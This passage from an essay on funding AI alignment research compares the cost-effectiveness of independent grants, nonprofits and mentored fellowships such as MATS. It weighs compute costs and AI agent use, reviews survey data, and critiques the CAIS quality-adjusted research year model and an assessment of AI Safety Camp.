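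### Schemes that give outsiders compute

The Alignment Project offers compute along with grants that have averaged about £450,000. According to the UK government, the first 60 winners came from eight countries, out of applicants from 466 institutions in 42 countries. The winners include LawZero and academics from Yale, MIT and Stanford, and their fields range from mathematics to cognitive science.

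When the Alignment Project began in 2025, the UK government announced up to £5 million in cloud credits from Amazon Web Services (AWS). Divided equally among 60 projects, that would be about £83,000 each, although a theorist might need none and an experimenter could use much more. Transformer's *UK launches £15 million AI alignment project* names Anthropic as a second source of compute. UK AISI's *The Alignment Project* offers credits for both cloud computing and paid access to AI models, and an experienced alignment researcher to discuss ideas with.

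Independent teams anywhere in the world could apply, but the payment terms suit institutions better. UK AISI pays monthly in arrears, once the grantee has reported on agreed milestones. A team that spends £10,000 on GPU rental in its first month has to cover that and its members' living costs until the first payment arrives, whereas a university can easily wait. In exceptional cases the institute may make one payment in advance. Cloud credits solve the problem for compute, but they don't cover living costs.

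Applications are now closed. In February 2026 UK AISI planned a second round for the summer, but it now considers a similar programme in 2026 unlikely and expects to run further academic grant programmes instead. Independent researchers may find those programmes harder to enter. AISI says its Challenge Fund, for example, is open to researchers at academic institutions and nonprofits, and pays in arrears.

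Company schemes tend to have narrower conditions. Thinking Machines Lab's credits work only for open-weight models, and Anthropic's compute comes with a fellowship. An independent researcher planning an unusual experiment may do better with $10,000 in cash than with a larger credit that works on only one company's service.

### AI agents as hired labour

Until recently, researchers used compute mainly to run experiments. They can now also use it to run AI agents that do some of the supporting work, such as cleaning a dataset or watching a training run for faults. The researcher describes a task, and the agent writes and runs code for minutes or hours before returning a result. A lone researcher who once needed a salaried assistant for this work can now run several agents at once and pay only for what they use.

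OpenAI has published the most detailed figures on how much its own staff use agents. *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026) values the median researcher's use in October at $2,400 a day at list prices, up from a little over $600 in mid-August, according to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026). The highest use reached $23,000 a day, according to Udinmwen's *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (2026). The comparison with stipends below assumes 240 working days a year.

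| | Annual amount |
|---|---|
| LTFF's median stipend, 2022 to early 2023 | $60,000 |
| MATS fellowship, from January 2027 | $83,200 |
| Stipend in the Bay Area example | $140,000 |
| Agents, median OpenAI researcher, August 2026 | $144,000 |
| Agents, median OpenAI researcher, October 2026 | $576,000 |
| Agents, 90th percentile at OpenAI, August 2026 | $1,680,000 |
| Agents, heaviest use at OpenAI, October 2026 | $5,520,000 |

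In August, the median OpenAI researcher's agents cost about as much as the Bay Area grantee's stipend. In October, they cost four times as much. A grant of $150,000, the top of the Transformative AI Fund's usual range for individuals, would pay for 62 days of agent use at the October rate if none of it went to the researcher's living expenses.

OpenAI doesn't pay list price for its own models. That price has to cover development and profit as well as chips and electricity. If running the agents cost OpenAI 40% of the list price, which is only an assumption, $576,000 of use at list price would cost it about $230,000. An independent paying the full price would spend 2.5 times as much for the same work.

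OpenAI's costs include more than electricity and hardware, because the chips that run agents for its staff could be doing other work. In August, new security rules cut the GPUs available for one set of training jobs on Astra models by 59%, and OpenAI reported that jobs on other models took up about 85% of the freed capacity. With that much internal demand, using compute on one project means giving up another, so the real cost is probably between the running cost and the list price. Outsiders also sometimes pay less than list price, when a company or funder gives them credits.

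### Who gains from agents

Agents may let one person do the work of a team, which could help independent researchers. In October, OpenAI's researchers each ran an average of 5.7 eight-hour workdays of agent time per day, and more than two-thirds had an average daily peak of at least four agents running at once. In a survey of 101 people at the company, the median respondent said they would give up 40% of their team's headcount for three months of access to frontier agents. The question was hypothetical, but the answer suggests that staff see agents as a substitute for some human labour.

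Agents can also replace some of the help researchers get from colleagues. Several OpenAI teams used to hold office hours where researchers could bring broken experiments. Attendance fell during 2026, and one team stopped holding them. Independents have never had this kind of help, so they may gain more from a capable troubleshooting agent than researchers who sit next to an expert. But they first have to build the research systems their agents work in, which OpenAI already has.

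Running time is a poor measure of research, however. OpenAI's agents finished 46% of the tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and 35% of those that would take four to eight. They succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved checking training runs, but failed at 75% of complex coding tasks for the software that serves models. The company's staff also complained of "AI slop" and poor research judgement. In the first half of the year, more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks needed a person to step in at least once. Someone working alone has to do all of that checking, so a tenth agent may mostly add results they don't have time to read.

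The best available estimate of the overall effect of AI assistance is for a company with vast amounts of compute. According to The Rundown AI, METR found that Anthropic's models were improving on benchmarks of clearly defined tasks at 1.9 times the historical rate, with a plausible range of 1.5 to 2.8. METR thought AI assistance probably explained most of the increase. This wasn't a controlled experiment, and gains on well-defined tasks may not carry over to open-ended alignment research.

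As a rough calculation, suppose a funder has $280,000. It can pay two independents $140,000 each, or pay one and spend the other $140,000 on agents, about $580 a day. The second option is better only if the agents more than double that person's output. METR's range for Anthropic includes a doubling, but it would be optimistic to assume that a lone researcher would do as well, and a second person would also bring their own ideas. Spending $14,000 a year on agents, or $58 a day, needs to raise output by only 10% to be worth the money, which looks easy for most people who run experiments. Researchers are likely to delegate the most suitable tasks first, so the first dollars spent on agents should raise output the most.

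The less hopeful view is that agents most help whoever can pay for the most compute. Mink, writing for The Rundown AI, argues that frontier companies have an advantage because they get new models early enough to develop ways of working with them and can afford to use those methods at scale. *The Shift to Agentic AI* (Johnston, Holtz and colleagues, 2026), which uses data on OpenAI's Codex agent, finds that use is lower and more uneven outside the company. It also finds that more than 10% of Codex users manage three or more agents at once at some point each week, so working this way isn't confined to AI companies.

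Falling prices help independent researchers catch up. Roodman (2026), in *The plunging price of thought*, estimates that the cost of a given level of AI performance has fallen about 13-fold a year since 2023, on benchmarks in maths, science and games of skill. If agents follow the same trend, work that costs $576,000 today will cost about $44,000 in a year, which an ordinary grant could include. But companies keep using more. Emberson, in *Coding-agent use at OpenAI is doubling roughly every month*, reports that growth rate for the value of agent use by OpenAI's researchers. It can't last long, since a year of it would multiply spending about 4,000 times. For now, though, use is growing far faster than prices are falling, and OpenAI's staff will have better agents by the time a grantee can afford today's.

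How much access to compute and models matters depends on the research. A theorist can prove a useful result without matching OpenAI's spending. In small experiments, AI agents help most when coding is the slow part, and less when the researcher is waiting for a GPU. OpenAI expects compute to become a more important limit as agents remove other bottlenecks. A researcher with ten agents can design experiments much faster but still needs hardware to run them, and only the AI companies have the hardware for experiments on frontier models.

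Funders largely determine the difference in access to compute and models between an independent researcher and a nonprofit. Both buy agents from the same companies, and a funder can add $50,000 of compute to a personal grant. Giving both the same compute budget would also shrink the percentage gap between their total costs. If the nonprofit's researchers have more agents only because donors gave it more money, its higher output is partly a result of that money, and a fair comparison has to include it.

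## Does supervision raise output enough to pay for itself?

The nonprofit in the Bay Area example had to make a researcher 1.7 times as productive to match the grant's output per dollar. This break-even ratio is the cost of a researcher-year in the more expensive setting divided by its cost in the cheaper one.

Suppose a year of research costs $250,000 in an organisation and $115,000 on a grant. These figures are illustrative, though both fall within the range of the budgets above. The year in the organisation costs about 2.2 times as much. Adding the same compute budget to both lowers that ratio.

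| Compute for each researcher | Organisation | Independent | Break-even ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $250,000 | $115,000 | 2.2 |
| $100,000 | $350,000 | $215,000 | 1.6 |
| $576,000 | $826,000 | $691,000 | 1.2 |

The last row uses what the median OpenAI researcher's agents cost in October at list prices. The organisation costs $135,000 more in every row, but when each researcher uses that much compute, it only has to raise output by a fifth to make up the difference. Expensive compute makes supervision easier to justify, because a badly chosen project wastes the compute as well as the salary.

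The ratio also falls if the researcher would do some alignment work without funding. The independent in the first example produced 10 points of research with a grant and 4 without, a gain of 6 points. If that grant costs $115,000, an organisation costing $250,000 has to add 13 points to match that gain per dollar, for a total of 17 points from the same person. This lowers the required ratio from 2.2 to 1.7 times the grantee's output.

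Supervision accounts for only part of the extra $135,000. In the earlier budgets, it has to raise output by only about a fifth to pay for itself when researchers are paid equally. Evidence of a 20% gain would therefore show that supervision is worth its cost, but not that an organisation produces more research per dollar than a cheap grant.

### What a manager can change

Choice of problem probably matters most, since a year of competent work on a useless question is worth very little. *MATS Winter 2023-24 Retrospective* (utilistrutil, Rocket and colleagues, 2024) describes how 63 scholars at MATS, the mentored fellowship, chose their problems. Most commonly, the mentor shaped a scholar's project without assigning it. One scholar praised their mentor's advice on research directions and thought they would have done far less valuable work alone. By the end, scholars rated their own research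 taste an average of 1.35 points higher out of 10. It's hard to know how much of that to believe, because there was no comparison group and people who have just spent ten weeks on something tend to think they got better at it.

A supervisor can also stop weak projects early. Suppose half of all projects are dead ends and a successful one takes six months. A researcher who also needs six months to recognise a dead end averages one success a year. If a supervisor spots dead ends after two months, the average time per success falls from twelve months to eight, and output rises by 50%. If the supervisor also mistakenly stops a third of the good projects after two months, the average time is ten months and the gain shrinks to 20%. The MATS surveys didn't measure this effect, so its size is guesswork.

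Feedback is easier to observe. MATS mentors spent a median of two hours a week, and a mean of three, communicating with each scholar. Research managers, who track scholars' progress but don't direct the science, gave mentors more information. One mentor said they would otherwise have noticed a scholar's problems much later or not at all.

Organisations can also divide the labour. The research managers helped scholars write reports, resolve disputes within teams and, in one case, set up cloud computing. This division of labour matters less now that AI agents can do some of the technical work.

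Deadlines may help people finish. Every scholar had to submit a research plan halfway through and give a talk at the end. When MATS surveyed 72 alumni of its earlier programmes in 2024, 68% had published alignment research during or since the fellowship. In the same survey, 78% said their publication "possibly" or "probably" would not have happened without it. An answer of "possibly" is weak evidence, and the most common kind of publication was a post on LessWrong, an online forum. Only 8% thought MATS had made their publication much better.

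The last advantage is continuity. When a grantee quits, the project usually stops, whereas an organisation can hand the code and data to a colleague. To use invented figures again, if one project in five loses its researcher and an organisation saves half of those, it completes 90% of its projects instead of 80%, a gain of 12.5%.

A 50% gain from stopping weak projects, 10% from feedback and practical help and 12.5% from continuity multiply to make a researcher about 1.9 times as productive. That is enough to justify the organisation with $100,000 of compute but not without it. With the more fallible supervisor, the researcher is only about 1.5 times as productive, which is not enough in either case. Whether it pays to employ someone can therefore depend on how well their manager judges research.

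### What MATS measured

MATS has come closest to quantifying the effect of supervision. Its research managers met scholars regularly, asked what was holding up their projects and passed the answers on to mentors. At the end of the ten-week programme, utilistrutil and colleagues asked scholars and mentors what difference the research managers had made.

| Reported effect of research management | Scholars, median | Scholars, mean | Mentors, median | Mentors, mean |
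|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extra work accomplished | 10% | 14% | 10% | 12% |
| Extra productive hours in ten weeks | 10 | 21 | 4 | 9 |
| Grant they would value equally | $1,000 | $1,711 | $3,000 | $5,900 |

The answers to the two questions aren't very consistent, though utilistrutil and colleagues call the questions functionally similar. Ten weeks of full-time work is about 400 hours, so 10 extra hours is a gain of 2.5%, a quarter of what the median scholar reported when asked for a percentage. Perhaps the managers helped scholars use their hours better without adding many, or perhaps people are bad at this kind of estimate.

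Even so, the service looks worth its cost. The 56 scholars who answered valued it at $95,810 in total, and the mentors valued it at $88,000. At the $200,000 a year assumed earlier, a manager costs about $38,500 for ten weeks, so the combined $183,810 would pay for nearly five managers. The service breaks even if each manager looks after about 12 scholars. This estimate relies on answers to a hypothetical question about a service the scholars got free.

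A few high valuations can also pull up the average. The previous summer, when MATS offered optional coaching in place of research management, scholars valued it at $3,705 on average, but the median was $750. Experience also seems to matter. One experienced researcher working alone in the winter programme didn't need help to stay on track, while another scholar wished they had had a research manager during their PhD.

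Mentors cost much more than research managers. Figures from utilistrutil and colleagues imply that, among people who reported gaining productive hours, the average mentor valued an hour at $690 and the average scholar at $160. At those rates, two hours of a mentor's time are worth about 8.6 hours of a scholar's. To pay for itself, two hours of mentoring therefore has to raise the scholar's output in a 40-hour week by 22%, and three hours has to raise it by 32%.

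Ninety-five percent of mentors said that taking on another scholar would have slowed their own projects. A funder who counts only the mentored researcher's output leaves out the research the mentor lost.

Nobody has measured the gain from mentorship in the same way. Scholars rated their mentors 8.1 out of 10, and 38% called mentorship the most valuable part of the programme. About a quarter of them would otherwise have spent the winter doing independent alignment research without a mentor. Their results would come closest to a direct comparison, but utilistrutil and colleagues don't report them separately.

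### The case for organisations

In the LTFF's 2020 question-and-answer session, Adam Gleave, then a manager at the fund and later a co-founder of FAR.AI, said he thought it was hard for people to do great work independently. Before funding someone to do so for a long time, he wanted a compelling case that no organisation would be a good home for them. He was happy to support people who didn't yet meet the hiring bar but probably would within a few years. But he saw "huge advantages" in an organisation's structure and mentorship, and if organisations were growing too slowly, he would rather help them grow faster.

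This was a grantmaker's judgement, and Gleave gave no figures for it. Another participant in the Long-Term Future Fund session replied that the founders of the existing safety organisations had no AI safety mentors, and that independents in 2020 had more support than those founders did. This participant thought that successful collaborations between independents eventually become organisations.

The founders' careers show that people can do great work without a mentor in the field. They don't show how often this happens, because people who tried the same thing and failed aren't among the founders. The founders might also have achieved more with a good supervisor.

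Gleave said he could become more enthusiastic if independent researchers formed flourishing communities. This has partly happened since. Of the 36 scholars MATS accepted for an extension after its winter 2023–24 programme, 56% worked from the London Initiative for Safe AI, a shared office, and another 11% from FAR.AI's workspace in Berkeley. In the alumni survey, 82% said their peers were the most valuable part of MATS or a significant part of its value, and 72% said the same of mentorship. One respondent called independent research "incredibly grueling and lonesome" and said the connections made at MATS had helped a great deal.

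That suggests some of the benefit people credit to organisations comes from having colleagues rather than a boss. A desk in a shared office costs far less than a manager. At the $6,000 a year assumed earlier, it adds about 4% to the cost of the Bay Area grant, so even a small increase in output would pay for it.

Marius Hobbhahn made a different argument for organisations in 2023, soon after founding Apollo Research, the safety organisation he runs. He argued that far more people were good enough to do safety work than existing organisations could hire, and guessed that there were 2 to 20 times as many. He considered independent research a stopgap for a small group, because hardly anyone with a family or an established career would take the risk. He thought new organisations could employ the others. Even if some of these organisations failed, he thought the field would lose little, because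 many of their staff would otherwise have had no way to contribute.

Hobbhahn acknowledged his bias as a founder, and he based his estimate of the gap on intuition and on seeing how many good applicants organisations turned down. His argument is mostly about who will do the research, not how much a manager adds. If an experienced engineer would accept a job but refuse a grant, the break-even ratio doesn't apply to that engineer, because the cheaper option isn't available. The funder has to compare the engineer in the job with whoever would accept the grant.

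The shortage of jobs can also count in favour of independents. Asya Bergal, another LTFF manager in the 2020 session, agreed with a participant that entry-level jobs in AI safety were so competitive that a rejection was weak evidence of whether someone could do well, and she saw this as a reason to fund independent work. Gleave added that employers avoid risky hires because firing people damages morale and trial periods take a lot of supervision. A grant lets such a person build a body of work that an employer can judge. So even someone who thinks organisations produce more research per person can see a short grant as a cheap way to find out whom to hire.

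New organisations don't have to be expensive. In the comments on *MATS Winter 2023-24 Retrospective*, one person guessed that $300,000 would cover about nine months of salary and compute for a team of three, and another thought this reasonable but on the low side. That is $133,000 per person for a full year, compared with the $115,000 grant in the illustration. Working together would have to raise each person's output by about 16% to cover the difference, or by less if compute is left out of the team's budget.

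But the low cost comes from doing without most of the management. In the same discussion, Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind, who has mentored many MATS scholars, was sceptical of inexperienced researchers starting organisations, because success is very hard and experience makes it much easier. Hobbhahn answered this kind of worry by saying that people can learn to lead research by doing it, and that a new team can begin by extending other people's work. Both positions are plausible, but neither man offered a success rate for new organisations.

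### The case for independents

Many who prefer independents accept that organisations produce more work but question whether it is the right work. In an online discussion about whether to fund people or projects, one commenter said that jobs at AI companies had led many alignment researchers into capabilities work, which makes AI systems more powerful, and that academics often chase prestige instead of solving the problem. The commenter thought most of the best research came from independents and very small organisations, including teams of three or four people.

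This commenter granted that many independents never get anywhere and that organisations get more reliable output from their employees. Independents could still produce more on average if a few successes make up most of the value. Suppose nine out of ten independents produce nothing and the tenth produces 100 points of value, while ten employees produce 8 points each. The typical employee produces far more than the typical independent, but the independents average 10 points and the employees 8.

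The claim about the best work is still one person's opinion, with no count of papers or ranking behind it. It also groups people on personal grants with small organisations that pay salaries. If those small teams did much of the good work, the lesson for a funder may be to avoid large organisations rather than all organisations.

Gleave said that some of his LTFF colleagues worried more than he did about perverse incentives in established organisations, especially universities, and so were more willing to fund independents. *Several promising software engineers have asked me* argues that pressure to advance the technology distorts what people at AI companies think and do. It claims that most of these companies' safety work helps to enable or excuse further scaling and does not address the hard problems of alignment.

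Money could have a similar effect on smaller organisations. *Who Aligns the Alignment Researchers* argues that any AI research organisation has a financial incentive to drift towards capabilities, because far more capital is available for capabilities than for safety. As evidence, it notes that no organisation founded to do capabilities research has drifted towards safety.

If these critics are right, the break-even ratio rises. For example, if a quarter of an organisation's output does nothing for alignment while all of an independent researcher's output is relevant, the ratio of 2.2 becomes 2.9, and the ratio of 1.6 becomes 2.2. If some of the organisation's research made things worse, the ratio would rise further.

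In the MATS discussion, Nanda defended the companies' alignment teams, saying their work is generally good and useful, though he noted that he was biased. He argued that whichever company builds the most advanced AI will need an excellent alignment team, and that some of the research requires direct access to frontier models. The disagreement is partly about which research helps, so counting papers can't resolve it.

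Career data can at least show how many people leave safety work. In the 2024 alumni survey, 1.4% of respondents were working on AI capabilities, or 4.1% if two late responses are included. Fewer than half of eligible alumni responded, and people who had moved into capabilities work may have been less inclined to answer a survey from an AI safety programme. Later career data from MATS showed about eight alumni in safety jobs for every one in a capabilities job, so roughly one in nine of those alumni worked on capabilities. That is still a small minority, but a much larger share than in the survey.

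Those figures are based on job titles, so they would not show if a safety researcher moved to less useful problems but kept the title. MATS also asked mentors to rate how strongly scholars were motivated by reducing AI risk, and the median rating was 8 out of 10. A critic in the discussion was unconvinced because some mentors worked at the companies in question.

The worry about companies is less pressing for most donors, because their money goes to nonprofits and universities. It still applies to a nonprofit that relies on an AI company for compute or hopes to sell a product. Independents face similar pressures, since they have to please whoever might renew their grant, and many want a job later. When MATS asked 23 scholars which employers they would like to see at a career fair, the top three were Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. A charity-funded researcher who hopes to work at one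 of them has a reason to choose problems that company cares about.

### Mentored fellowships

MATS fellows usually work on a project of their own, which they define with their mentor in the first weeks, and check in with a research manager as they go. MATS also requires two milestones, most recently a written plan and a poster.

Speaking for MATS during its fundraising for 2026, Ryan Kidd put the cost of each additional fellow at $40,800. The summer 2026 programme offered a $15,000 stipend and $12,000 for compute, which leaves $13,800 of the $40,800 for everything else if the fellow spends the whole compute budget. For winter 2027, MATS has raised the compute limit for technical fellows to $16,000 a month, twice the $8,000 it offered in autumn. Anthropic says its 2026 fellows get about $15,000 a month for compute.

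| Cost per fellow | MATS, summer 2026 | MATS technical, winter 2027 | Anthropic, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length | 12 weeks | 12 weeks | 4 months |
| Stipend | $15,000 | $19,200 | $66,700 |
| Compute, if fully used | $12,000 | $44,300 | $60,000 |
| Housing, meals, travel, office and research managers | $13,800 | $13,800 (assumed) | not published |
| **Total** | **$40,800** | **$77,300** | **$126,700 or more** |
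| **Annual rate** | **$177,000** | **$335,000** | **$380,000 or more** |

Without compute, the summer programme costs $125,000 at an annual rate, less than the Bay Area grantee's $157,000. Kidd's figure is for an additional fellow, so it probably leaves out most of the fixed cost of running MATS, and the average fellow costs more. The winter total is an upper limit, because few people will use their full compute budget.

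MATS reports that 446 fellows have co-authored more than 150 papers, which other researchers have cited over 7,400 times. That is about one paper for every three fellows, or $121,000 per paper at $40,800 per fellow. Fellows often finish papers later with other funding, which makes the true cost higher, but earlier cohorts may have had smaller stipends and compute budgets, which would make it lower.

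Papers are only part of what the money buys. About 80% of MATS alumni now work in AI safety or security, and around 10% have co-founded an organisation. Hobbhahn says Apollo Research almost certainly would not have existed without MATS, so his case for organisations rests partly on one that a fellowship made possible.

Over 80% of fellows in earlier Anthropic cohorts produced papers, which is fairly close to Anthropic's goal when it launched the programme in 2024, that every fellow would write a paper as first or joint first author. Dividing $126,700 by 0.8 gives about $158,000 per fellow with a paper. This isn't comparable with the MATS figure, because several fellows may share one paper, and Anthropic's fellows have longer to finish.

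Anthropic's fellows mainly use open-source models and AI systems that anyone can pay to access, so an independent with the same compute budget could run many of the same experiments. The fellowship adds a mentor, colleagues and a demanding selection process, but nobody can tell from the published results how much each contributes. Selection alone could explain much of the output. MATS accepted 15% of its 429 applicants in winter 2023–24, and people that good might have written papers without the program.

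The MATS budget allows a rough estimate of what supervision costs. At the $3,000 a month assumed earlier, housing and a desk for twelve weeks take about $8,300 of the $13,800, leaving $5,500 for meals, travel and research managers. Two hours a week with a mentor adds up to 24 hours. An employer that spends $500,000 a year on a senior researcher pays roughly $250 an hour, so the mentor's time costs it $6,000. At the mentors' own valuation of $690 an hour, that time is worth $16,600.

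Supervision then costs between $11,500 and $22,100 per fellow, or $50,000 to $96,000 annualized. The lower figure matches the $50,000 for management and administration in the earlier nonprofit budget. But a fellowship can look much cheaper than a nonprofit because a mentor's regular employer may be paying for the mentor's time. That works as long as employers will lend their senior researchers, and a funder can't double the number of fellows without finding more mentor time.

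Research managers are easier to hire, and a funder could provide them to people on personal grants. They may even be more useful to independents. MATS found research management more helpful in its extension phase, when scholars had less contact with their mentors, than in the main programme.

If a $200,000 manager supervises 12 grantees, supervision costs about $16,700 per grantee. To justify that cost for a grantee on the $157,000 Bay Area grant, the manager has to raise output by 11%, which is close to the increase MATS scholars reported. If the grantee also has $100,000 of compute, a 6.5% increase is enough.

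## What have funders and analysts estimated?

A funder who knows the break-even ratio still has to judge how much more a researcher would produce in an organisation than independently. Nobody seems to have published an estimate of this, or any other direct comparison of a dollar spent on independent alignment research with a dollar spent on institutional research. In *Shallow review of cost-effectivness of technical AI safety orgs*, Kniejski reported finding only four cost-effectiveness estimates on the EA Forum and LessWrong, where people in the field post much of such analysis: a model from the Center for AI Safety (CAIS), an assessment of AI Safety Camp, a set of evaluations by the researcher Nuño Sempere, and MATS's assessment of itself.

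None of the four compares self-directed grantees with salaried researchers. They do give prices and values for researchers in general, and two other exercises assessed grants to individuals and organisations on a roughly common scale.

### The quality-adjusted research year

The CAIS model measures research in quality-adjusted research years, or QARYs. *Cost-effectiveness of student programs for AI safety research* (2023) defines one QARY as 2,000 hours of work by a machine learning research scientist of average ability, at peak productivity, in the present. The work must be as relevant to safety as research on adversarial robustness, which aims to stop people from fooling AI systems with specially altered inputs. Better or more relevant work counts for more than one QARY a year, and work done later counts for less.

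The number of QARYs a person produces is:

QARYs = type × ability × ∫₀⁶⁰ (hours × relevance × productivity × time discount × chance of staying in AI) dt

"Type" is how much an hour of work by this kind of researcher is worth relative to an hour of a scientist's. CAIS gives a scientist a weight of 1, a professor 10, and an engineer or PhD student 0.1. The integral adds up the other factors over the 60 years after a programme starts. Cost-effectiveness is the programme's gain in QARYs divided by its cost.

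In an example from the same post, a $200,000 programme supports ten undergraduates. Each has a 2% chance of becoming a scientist and working for 58 years, so each produces 0.02 × 58 = 1.16 QARYs on average. If their work would otherwise have had no relevance to safety, the programme gains 11.6 QARYs, or 58 per $1 million.

CAIS compared its student programmes with paying a scientist for one year or a PhD student for five. Both would work on trojans, which are hidden behaviours planted in an AI model and triggered by a particular input. CAIS considers trojan research ten times as relevant as adversarial robustness research and assumes both people would otherwise do irrelevant work.

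| | Scientist | PhD student |
|---|---|---|
| Years funded | 1 | 5 |
| Cost | $500,000 | $250,000 |
| Type | 1 | 0.1 |
| Ability | 10 | 10 |
| Relevance | 10 | 10 |
| Average time discount, at 20% a year | 0.90 | 0.60 |
| Productivity and remaining factors | 0.94 | 0.29 |
| **QARYs** | **84** | **8.7** |
| **QARYs per $1 million** | **170** | **35** |

The figures for productivity and the remaining factors are the values needed to reach the published totals. A reply in the post's discussion explained the student's total using rougher numbers, 0.5 for productivity and 0.5 for the discount, which give 12.5 QARYs instead of 8.7.

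The scientist produces about 48 times as many QARYs per year of work as the student. The type weights account for a factor of 10, productivity for about 3.2 and the time discount for about 1.5. The scientist also costs ten times as much per year, which offsets the type weights, so the scientist produces about 4.8 times as many QARYs per dollar.

The comparison therefore depends heavily on the student's weight of 0.1. The reply defended this weight on the grounds that few PhD graduates become scientists and that the average scientist probably has more than ten times as many citations. But the model already assumes that this student is ten times as able as the average researcher in the field, and it separately reduces the student's output for inexperience. It's hard to see why someone that good should also get the weight of a typical student. With a weight of 0.5 and no other changes, the student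 produces 43.5 QARYs, or 174 per $1 million, and narrowly beats the scientist. The two are equal at a weight of about 0.48.

The ability figure is doubtful too. A reader who looked through the project's code found every ability setting in the parameter files equal to 1 and asked where the 10 came from. The published 84 requires an ability of 10, because relevance alone would produce only 8.4. Changing ability to 1 for both people leaves the scientist 4.8 times ahead of the student, but it lowers their totals to 17 and 3.5 QARYs per $1 million. The scientist was originally about nine times better than CAIS's discontinued summer course for undergraduates, but now falls behind the course's 19.

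The 20% discount matters less. CAIS based it on the idea that research fields grow exponentially at first, so starting one a year earlier could leave it with 20% more researchers. It also thought 30% plausible. With no discount, the scientist's lead over the student shrinks from 4.8 to a little over 3.

### An independent researcher in the QARY model

Neither baseline is an independent researcher, but the model can be applied to one. The researcher in the Bay Area example cost $156,760 a year on a grant and $268,640 at a nonprofit. If that person would produce CAIS's 84 QARYs at the nonprofit, the result for the grant depends on what changes when they work alone.

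| Assumption about the grantee | QARYs per $1 million, grant | QARYs per $1 million, nonprofit |
|---|---|---|
| Identical work in both settings | 540 | 310 |
| Topic half as relevant | 270 | 310 |
| Same weight as a PhD student | 54 | 310 |

If the grantee and the nonprofit researcher do identical work, the grant buys 1.7 times as much per dollar, which is the ratio of their prices. The model has no input for a manager or colleagues, so a funder who thinks they help has to enter higher productivity or relevance for the researcher who has them. The grant's price advantage disappears if the grantee's topic is less than about 58% as relevant as the one a nonprofit would have chosen.

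The last row shows a bigger problem. CAIS's list of researcher types doesn't include independents, so someone has to decide whether to weight a self-directed grantee as a scientist or a student. That choice changes the answer tenfold, much more than any plausible difference in overhead. The lower weight would be far too low for a grantee with a record of good work. It might be fair for someone in their first year, but then they should be compared with a nonprofit employee who is also a beginner.

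According to *Cost-effectiveness of student programs for AI safety research*, most of the model's inputs were second-hand and given after "a short moment of thought". CAIS then adjusted them to be consistent with each other and to reflect the beliefs of its staff and outside practitioners. The relevance of research topics is especially contentious, and switching between two plausible views of which topics matter can change a programme's estimated value by a factor of 1,000. The model is therefore more useful for identifying why people disagree than for determining who is right.

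### The cost of a new researcher

AI Safety Camp, one of the mentored fellowships, puts newcomers in small teams for a few weeks. Its organisers commissioned the consultancy Arb Research to assess it. Arb thought the camp's main contribution was new researchers rather than papers, and tried to count those researchers.

Arb looked up the careers of 101 participants from the fourth, fifth and sixth camps and found 21 who first published on AI or AI safety after the camp, not counting work from their camp project. It then removed people with earlier research experience in AI or related fields, which left eight of the 101, or 7.9%, whose careers the camp had plausibly changed. Arb also surveyed past participants and got 24 replies, about a tenth of the total. Four respondents said the camp had been pivotal. If the camp made no difference to anyone who didn't reply, the rate is 1.6%. Arb settled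 on 5% to 10% and put a 70% probability on that range.

The organisers had proposed spending $60,000 to $300,000 a year, and Arb assumed about 100 participants.

| Share who become researchers because of the camp | $60,000 budget | $300,000 budget |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | $6,000 each | $30,000 each |
| 5% | $12,000 each | $60,000 each |
| 1.6% | $37,500 each | $187,500 each |

Arb calculated the first two rows and treats $12,000 to $30,000 as the most likely range. The last row uses the lowest rate from the survey.

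The weakest assumption is that those eight people would not have become researchers anyway. Everyone who applies to the camp is already interested in AI safety, and Arb had no comparison group. Sempere (2026), in *Thresholds for funding existential risk interventions*, suggests that a better test for fellowships would compare applicants just above the bar for acceptance with those just below it. Arb was also working for the camp's organisers, and Arb's co-founder, Gavin Leech, was one of the respondents who credited the camp with their move into the field.

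The budget also leaves out the participants' time. If 100 people each give 100 hours and an hour is worth $25, they contribute $250,000 a year. At Arb's conversion rates, that adds $25,000 to $50,000 to the cost of each new researcher.

Arb compared the camp's $12,000 to $30,000 with LTFF's grants for "upskilling", which paid an average annual rate of about $53,000, according to its calculation from the fund's database. The comparison favors LTFF in one way, because it assumes that every grant produces a researcher the field would otherwise have lacked. If only half do, the cost per additional researcher doubles to $106,000. But LTFF's money pays for much more training than a camp can offer in a few weeks. The same person may well go through both, in which case the two costs add up.

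### Recruiting people and paying for research

A new researcher produces nothing for the field until somebody pays for their work. Arb estimated that LTFF spent about $80,000 a year supporting each researcher, somewhat more than the $60,000 median for the grants in 2022 and early 2023. If a funder spends $30,000 to bring someone into the field and then $80,000 a year on their research for three years, the total is $270,000, or $90,000 per year of research. An established researcher would cost the funder $80,000 a year and would probably do better work at first.

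The result changes if a company or government hires the newcomer and pays the salary. The funder then gets three years of research for $30,000, or $10,000 a year. But if the employer would otherwise have hired another good candidate, the field gains only the difference between the two candidates' work.

Arb tentatively concluded that spending about $40,000 to create a new researcher does slightly more good than spending $80,000 on a typical existing one for a year. It noted that this depends on whether the field is shorter of people or money. The conclusion is easier to defend in 2026, when Coefficient Giving has a much larger budget, than in a year when funders were turning away good projects. But it is weaker if, as the Transformative AI Fund believes, the field now lacks organisations to employ people.

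The assessment doesn't measure research quality, either. Someone with one minor publication counts as a new researcher, the same as Lucius Bushnaq, a camp participant who became a research scientist at Apollo Research. A programme could halve its cost per researcher by admitting twice as many people for the same money, yet produce less research of value.

Arb puts the pay of a junior researcher working independently at $60,000 a year, and that of technical staff at private organisations at $200,000 to $300,000 in base salary, or up to $1 million with equity at OpenAI or Anthropic. The base salaries are 3.3 to 5 times the independent researcher's pay, but this ratio compares beginners with experienced staff.

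### What people would pay for one more researcher

Scott Alexander asked readers of his blog who had experience in alignment, and especially in grantmaking, to place values on various goods. He reported 61 responses in *Results of an informal survey on AI grantmaking* and kept 50, excluding the rest mostly because the respondents had failed a question that checked whether they understood the task.

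Alexander asked people to value goods in units of one extra technical alignment researcher graduating from a programme like MATS. He told them to imagine a typical graduate, not the last one admitted. One of the goods was $1 million for a smart grantmaker who shared the respondent's values. The median answer was eight researchers, which works out at $125,000 per researcher. Answers varied widely, and Alexander recommended using the results only as a very rough starting point.

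The $125,000 is what respondents thought a researcher was worth, not what one costs. At that value, they would choose another researcher over $100,000 for a good grantmaker, but would choose $150,000 for the grantmaker over another researcher.

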